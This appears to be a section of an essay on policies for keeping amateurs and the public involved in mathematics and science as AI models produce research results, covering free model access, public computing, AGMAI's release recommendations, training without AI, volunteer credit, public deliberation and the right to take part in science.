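The labels also help answer the objection that slower research would lead to more deaths, because doctors could use a treatment that had passed its trials while it was still labelled "verified". The objection is harder to answer when the research itself would go faster if nobody tried to understand it. Heidari and Mohseni would allow researchers to work this way if the stakes were exceptional, the people affected or their representatives had decided on it democratically, the researchers disclosed it, and the results got priority for later explanation. They admit that money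 spent on explaining a treatment that works is not available for finding the next one. Democratic decisions also take time. In a pandemic, a three-month debate would defeat the purpose, so a government would need to agree the rules beforehand.

Heidari and Mohseni also answer the objection that everyone already depends on experts, so depending on AI is nothing new. They reply that a human expert belongs to the community and can be questioned and held responsible. When nobody understands an AI system's result, the community as a whole has lost something.

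This is a good reply on behalf of scientists, but it matters less to a patient who can't follow immunology and has to trust somebody either way. The test also requires little of ordinary people. If 200 specialists could explain every new result in number theory and trained their own successors, they would pass the first part without any amateurs. The second part gives the people affected by research some authority over its goals but doesn't require them to do any of the research. Keeping ordinary people in research therefore takes other policies.

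| Policy | Measure it would mainly raise | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Free or public access to AI | Number taking part and share of the work | Lower-ranked universities' gains after AlphaFold's release |
| Rules for unreleased models | Say over results | OpenAI changed how it published, but not what it tested |
| Training and beginners' tasks without AI | Number taking part and, later, say over results | Short experiments on learning and on volunteers' visits |
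| Credit for contributors | Number taking part | An award for newcomers on German Wikipedia |
| Public deliberation | Say over questions | Patients and researchers choose different questions |
| The right to science | Say over questions | None |

### Free access to AI models

The simplest way to widen access is for a company to give its product away. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 academic researchers. It received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, and held a lottery for the first 10,000 places, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). In November it raised the total to 200,000. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* describes a new round of 50,000 grants, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators.

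OpenAI is awarding the new grants to eligible researchers in order of application. This favours people who can apply on the first morning, whereas a lottery would give a lecturer with a heavy teaching load the same chance as anyone else. OpenAI promised, though, to email those already on the waiting list before applications opened.

The programme will probably help junior and poorly funded researchers more than amateurs. InternetUA's *OpenAI безкоштовно відкриє доступ до ШІ для 100 тисяч науковців* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that the July places were for people at selected academic institutions, so Liam Price would not have qualified. The new grants are for ChatGPT Plus, which is cheaper than the Pro subscription Price used. The programme does not include the unreleased models that solved the most famous problems.

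There is no good evidence yet on what free access has achieved. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports on more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Because they already used the product, their expectations don't show whether a free subscription brings in anyone who would otherwise have been left out. The gains lower-ranked universities made after AlphaFold's release are better evidence, though free release may not explain all of them.

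### Public computing

A company can end a free programme at any time. Governments and universities could instead buy computers and let researchers run open-weight models on them. The *Leiden Declaration*, which more than 2,600 people have signed, recommends public computing at university, national and international levels, and research laboratories without industry funding. It also suggests that mathematicians consider using smaller or non-proprietary tools, even if this delays their results. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) also argues that mathematicians should build infrastructure for academic needs.

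Heidari and Mohseni give another reason for publicly governed models. If a few companies supply all the AI that scientists use, their design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others. A public body could at least be made to explain its choices.

New York State has a consortium for AI research, Empire AI, and the Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) announces grants for work connected with it. Such programmes mostly help people in places that can afford them. In *Responsible AI for Research*, Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor describe a division of the world into a "Compute North" with public cloud computing suited to developing AI, a "Compute South" whose equipment is mainly good for running it, and "Compute Deserts" with no equipment particularly suited to either. They note that even in rich countries, often only the most powerful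 companies and a few prestigious institutions can develop large models.

Cost also forces a choice between helping many people a little and a few people a lot. OpenAI's programme is part of a package of more than $250 million for science. Divided among 200,000 researchers, that sum would give each of them $1,250. At public prices, it could instead pay for 38 projects the size of the Navier–Stokes run. Dividing the money would help far more people take part, but none of them could compete with a company on a famous problem.

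Whoever runs a public computer must also decide who gets to use it. A panel of professors that ranks proposals by the applicants' publications would shut amateurs out again. Setting aside 1% of the computer's time for people who don't belong to an institution would take little from other users, though somebody would have to read the applications.

### The Advisory Group's recommendations

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems besides Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the company had been discussing how to inform mathematicians. OpenAI had approached several about an outside board, but they set up an independent group instead, with the company's agreement.

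The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. It advises any AI company whose models could greatly affect mathematics, but has no power over those companies' decisions, according to *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (AGMAI, 2026). In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Hairer responds to rumours that OpenAI controls the group by saying that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

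The group asked mathematicians how a company should release such results, and more than 600 replied. Eight days after the announcement, it published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, meaning more than supported any alternative but not necessarily a majority. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other people can't use, then gives recommendations for companies that continue.

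OpenAI released its results a week later and said it had drawn on the advice.

| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's release in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models others can't use | Said it was important to continue |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring others |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
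| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it had tried |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Provided complete ones for 42% of the problems |
| Fund work on understanding the results | Promised workshops and conferences, and later pledged $5 million |

OpenAI argued that it has to test its internal models on mathematics to develop the tools it wants to give scientists. On 26 October it announced three more discoveries, including that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, is false. This time it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to make sense of the results and advise on how to release them (OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*).

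OpenAI's $5 million is part of a $15 million effort that the Simons Foundation (2026) announced on 15 October. The other partners are Anthropic and the foundation, and the total includes resources as well as money, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's repository then held 719 manuscripts. Divided among them, the $15 million would provide about $21,000 each, perhaps enough for a month or two of a mathematician's time. The $15 million is also roughly what OpenAI's September computing would have cost at public prices.

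A mathematician without access to the model benefits from a readable proof but still can't produce the next one. Capucci (2026), summarizing the recommendations, reports the group's view that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models.

### Whether mathematicians can make companies listen

In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) wants mathematicians to adopt a rule from experimental science. Anyone who publishes a proof found with AI agents should explain exactly how they used the agents, so that others can learn the method. One reader objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit replied that repeatability wasn't the point, since mathematicians need to know what the new tools do before they can decide how to deal with them.

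His readers also disagreed about whether companies would have any reason to comply. One thought that even a boycott by every academic would barely reduce the companies' revenue. Another thought the companies were more vulnerable, because customers may not want to buy tools from a company that might use the same tools to compete with them.

Mathematicians have something to offer companies that want publicity. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports on First Proof, a test of how well AI handles research-level mathematics. For its second round, the organisers require access and transparency from any company that wants to take part. The organisers have this leverage only while companies care about their scores.

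Biologists have changed how they share data before. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, recalls that during the Human Genome Project the Bermuda Principles called for the rapid release of DNA sequences. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement aimed to ensure that the people who produced the data got recognition, and it also gave funding agencies responsibilities. Public agencies and charities paid for much of that work, so they could make openness a condition of their grants. They can't do the same for research that AI companies fund themselves.

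Auffinger also describes what could happen without new rules. Some colleagues have told him they will no longer post on arXiv, and he now advises his students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. Amateurs would lose more from such secrecy than professors, who can still talk to each other in private.

### Training and beginners' tasks without AI

Heidari and Mohseni want junior researchers to work without AI on the parts of research that build skill, until they can do them competently. Examiners would test students by asking them to analyse data while the examiners watch, criticise unfamiliar work and defend their methods aloud. Heidari and Mohseni don't want universities to police this rule, because nobody can verify what a student does at home. Universities would reward supervisors for what their students go on to do, rather than for the number of papers they write together.

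In the same month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends keeping some ways to contribute to mathematics that don't depend on AI. It also recommends that departments give more weight to explaining results and asking good questions, and less to being first to prove something, particularly when AI could have produced the proof with little effort. The participants accept that the changes may give staff more work for a while.

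Students would also be at a disadvantage, because someone who spends two years learning to work unaided will probably publish less than a rival who uses AI from the first day. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that hiring committees look at a few works chosen by the applicant instead of counting papers. That would protect students who publish less only if most committees did it.

The evidence for this policy comes from the short experiments with programmers and school students, not from following scientists through a whole doctorate.

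Volunteer projects could similarly keep some easy tasks, as Zooniverse advises its research teams to do. Its blank-image experiment suggests that removing all the easy tasks can shorten volunteers' visits.

Giving volunteers tasks that a machine could do just as well may be make-work, and they could reasonably feel cheated if the project never used their answers.

A project can avoid this by having people check the machine. Suppose the hypothetical museum's program names the beetles in all 2,000,000 photographs. The museum draws 20,000 at random and shows them to volunteers without the program's answers. If the program turns out to be wrong about 5% of them, the margin of error is

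1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20,000) ≈ 0.003,

so the museum knows that the true error rate is between about 4.7% and 5.3%. At five votes per photograph, this takes 100,000 classifications, as many photographs as the volunteers used to handle in a year. Most would be easy enough for a beginner, and every answer would count.

This works only while the volunteers' combined answers are more accurate than the program's. If those answers are wrong 3% of the time, the museum can't use them to measure the error rate of a program that is wrong 0.1% of the time, and it would need experts. It could still offer volunteers the old photographs as practice, provided it told them so.

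### Credit for volunteers and amateurs

Crediting volunteers takes very little effort, and some projects already do it. NASA's Zooniverse projects and Foldit have named volunteers as authors. The Harvard participants want mathematicians to credit people for taking part in large collaborations and for maintaining crowd-sourced projects. They suggest listing what each author did under headings such as investigation, analysis and writing, as laboratory scientists often do.

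This would suit someone like Price, who could be listed as the person who chose the problem and ran the model. The traditional rule would be harder for him to meet. It requires authors to understand their paper's argument and to have checked it themselves, which AGMAI describes as one of the most important norms in mathematics, and Price could do neither. The Harvard participants would accept a collective understanding of the paper from authors who have not divided up their roles, so an amateur could still be a full author in a group with specialists.

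The best evidence that recognition keeps people involved is the experiment with an award for newcomers on German Wikipedia. But it measured activity in only one month on one site, and an award from fellow editors may feel different from being listed as one of 500 authors.

Credit may also be worth less as AI produces more. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman expects the number of AI proofs to grow faster than the number of human ones. If so, some loss in the value of people's credit may be unavoidable, and Bachman doesn't see how the declaration's recommendations would prevent it. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants a career than for a volunteer who is pleased to see their name on a paper.

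Being named as an author also gives people no say over what the next paper is about.

### Public deliberation on research priorities

People can influence research questions without doing research. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance in Britain has brought together patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. In 2015 the Netherlands invited everyone to send in questions for a national research agenda. It received almost 12,000, which experts merged into 140.

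The British case shows why this could matter. In 2015 Sally Crowe and her colleagues compared the treatments in the alliance's priorities with those in registered trials. Drugs made up about 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted tested, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Patients were more interested than researchers in treatments such as physiotherapy and psychological help. The comparison doesn't show that deliberation closes the gap, since a funder can ignore a list of priorities. The gap was also widest for companies, which have the least reason to follow a list drawn up by the public.

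AI could make consultation cheaper by sorting thousands of suggestions, which Heidari and Mohseni welcome. They also consider whether an AI system that knew everyone's values perfectly should choose the questions, and compare it to one that could predict an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who deliberated and voted. People also change their minds when they talk to each other, so there may be no fixed list of values for the system to find.

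Deliberation takes time, and the people who turn up may not be typical. A well-organised patients' group can send ten members to a meeting, while people with a rare disease may not know that anyone else has it. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore reserve deliberation for important decisions and let researchers settle routine ones. Choosing participants by lot and paying them would help make the group more representative, but would add to the cost.

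### The human right to take part in science

Unlike most of these policies, a legal right would not depend on anyone's goodwill, at least in principle. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, recognizes everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". More than 170 states have joined the treaty.

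In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty concluded in its General Comment 25 that people have a right to participate in scientific progress as well as to benefit from it. It rejected a narrower reading that covers only the benefits. On that reading, a person who gets a vaccine would have nothing to complain about, even if the imaginary oracle had made it. The committee explicitly included citizen science, and said that governments should not stand in people's way and should actively make it easier for them to take part. It also said that governments should make science policy through open and participatory processes as far as possible.

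This is the only policy here that treats participation as something ordinary people are owed. A citizen-science group could cite it when asking a ministry for money or a seat on a funding committee.

Enforcing the right is much harder. General comments are influential interpretations of the treaty, but they don't bind states. The treaty requires governments to realise its rights step by step, within the resources they have, so a government can usually say it is working on them. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it. Nobody seems to have shown that the right has increased participation anywhere.

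### Whether the policies protect the public or the profession

Professional mathematicians wrote most of the recommendations for mathematics and would receive much of the money, so an outsider might suspect them of protecting their own jobs. That suspicion is fair in some cases. Asking companies to leave advanced problems alone helps professors who hoped to solve them more than it helps people who want to know the answers. Public money for explaining AI proofs to other specialists may never benefit anyone else.

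However, amateurs often need professionals, as Price did. A field that stopped training specialists would have nobody to read the next amateur's work. The *Leiden Declaration* also asks mathematicians to welcome people from other disciplines, make their standards explicit and create ways for newcomers to take part. The Harvard participants want to offer the public "opportunities for deeper engagement" and to count that as a contribution to mathematics.

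A useful test of a rule is whether it judges people by their work or by their position. An oral examination is open to anyone who has learned the subject, while free subscriptions for staff at selected universities and automatic endorsements for people with the right email address depend on position. Professionals who want to show that they are protecting knowledge and not themselves could start by changing rules that judge people by position.

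### Competitors who do not comply

Some policies work even if only a few organizations adopt them. If one company publishes its prompts, everybody can learn from them, whatever its rivals do. One museum can give beginners useful work, and one funder can ask patients what they want to know.

AGMAI's main request, that companies stop testing their unreleased models on famous problems, is different because it depends on every company complying. If four companies stopped and a fifth continued, the fifth would solve many of the same problems a little later and get all the publicity, so the four would have a strong reason to start again. No company appears to have agreed to stop. In the two months after the request, OpenAI announced further major results and an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

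A government could turn the request into law, but other countries would have to do the same, and voters might ask why the state was protecting open problems in mathematics. It would be easier to justify a law that required companies to give outside researchers access to a model within a fixed time of using it to produce published results. The company would keep its head start, but outsiders would know how long it could last. Some models may be dangerous to release, for instance because they are good at breaking into computer systems, so a regulator would need the power to grant exceptions, which would give companies a reason to describe their best models as dangerous.
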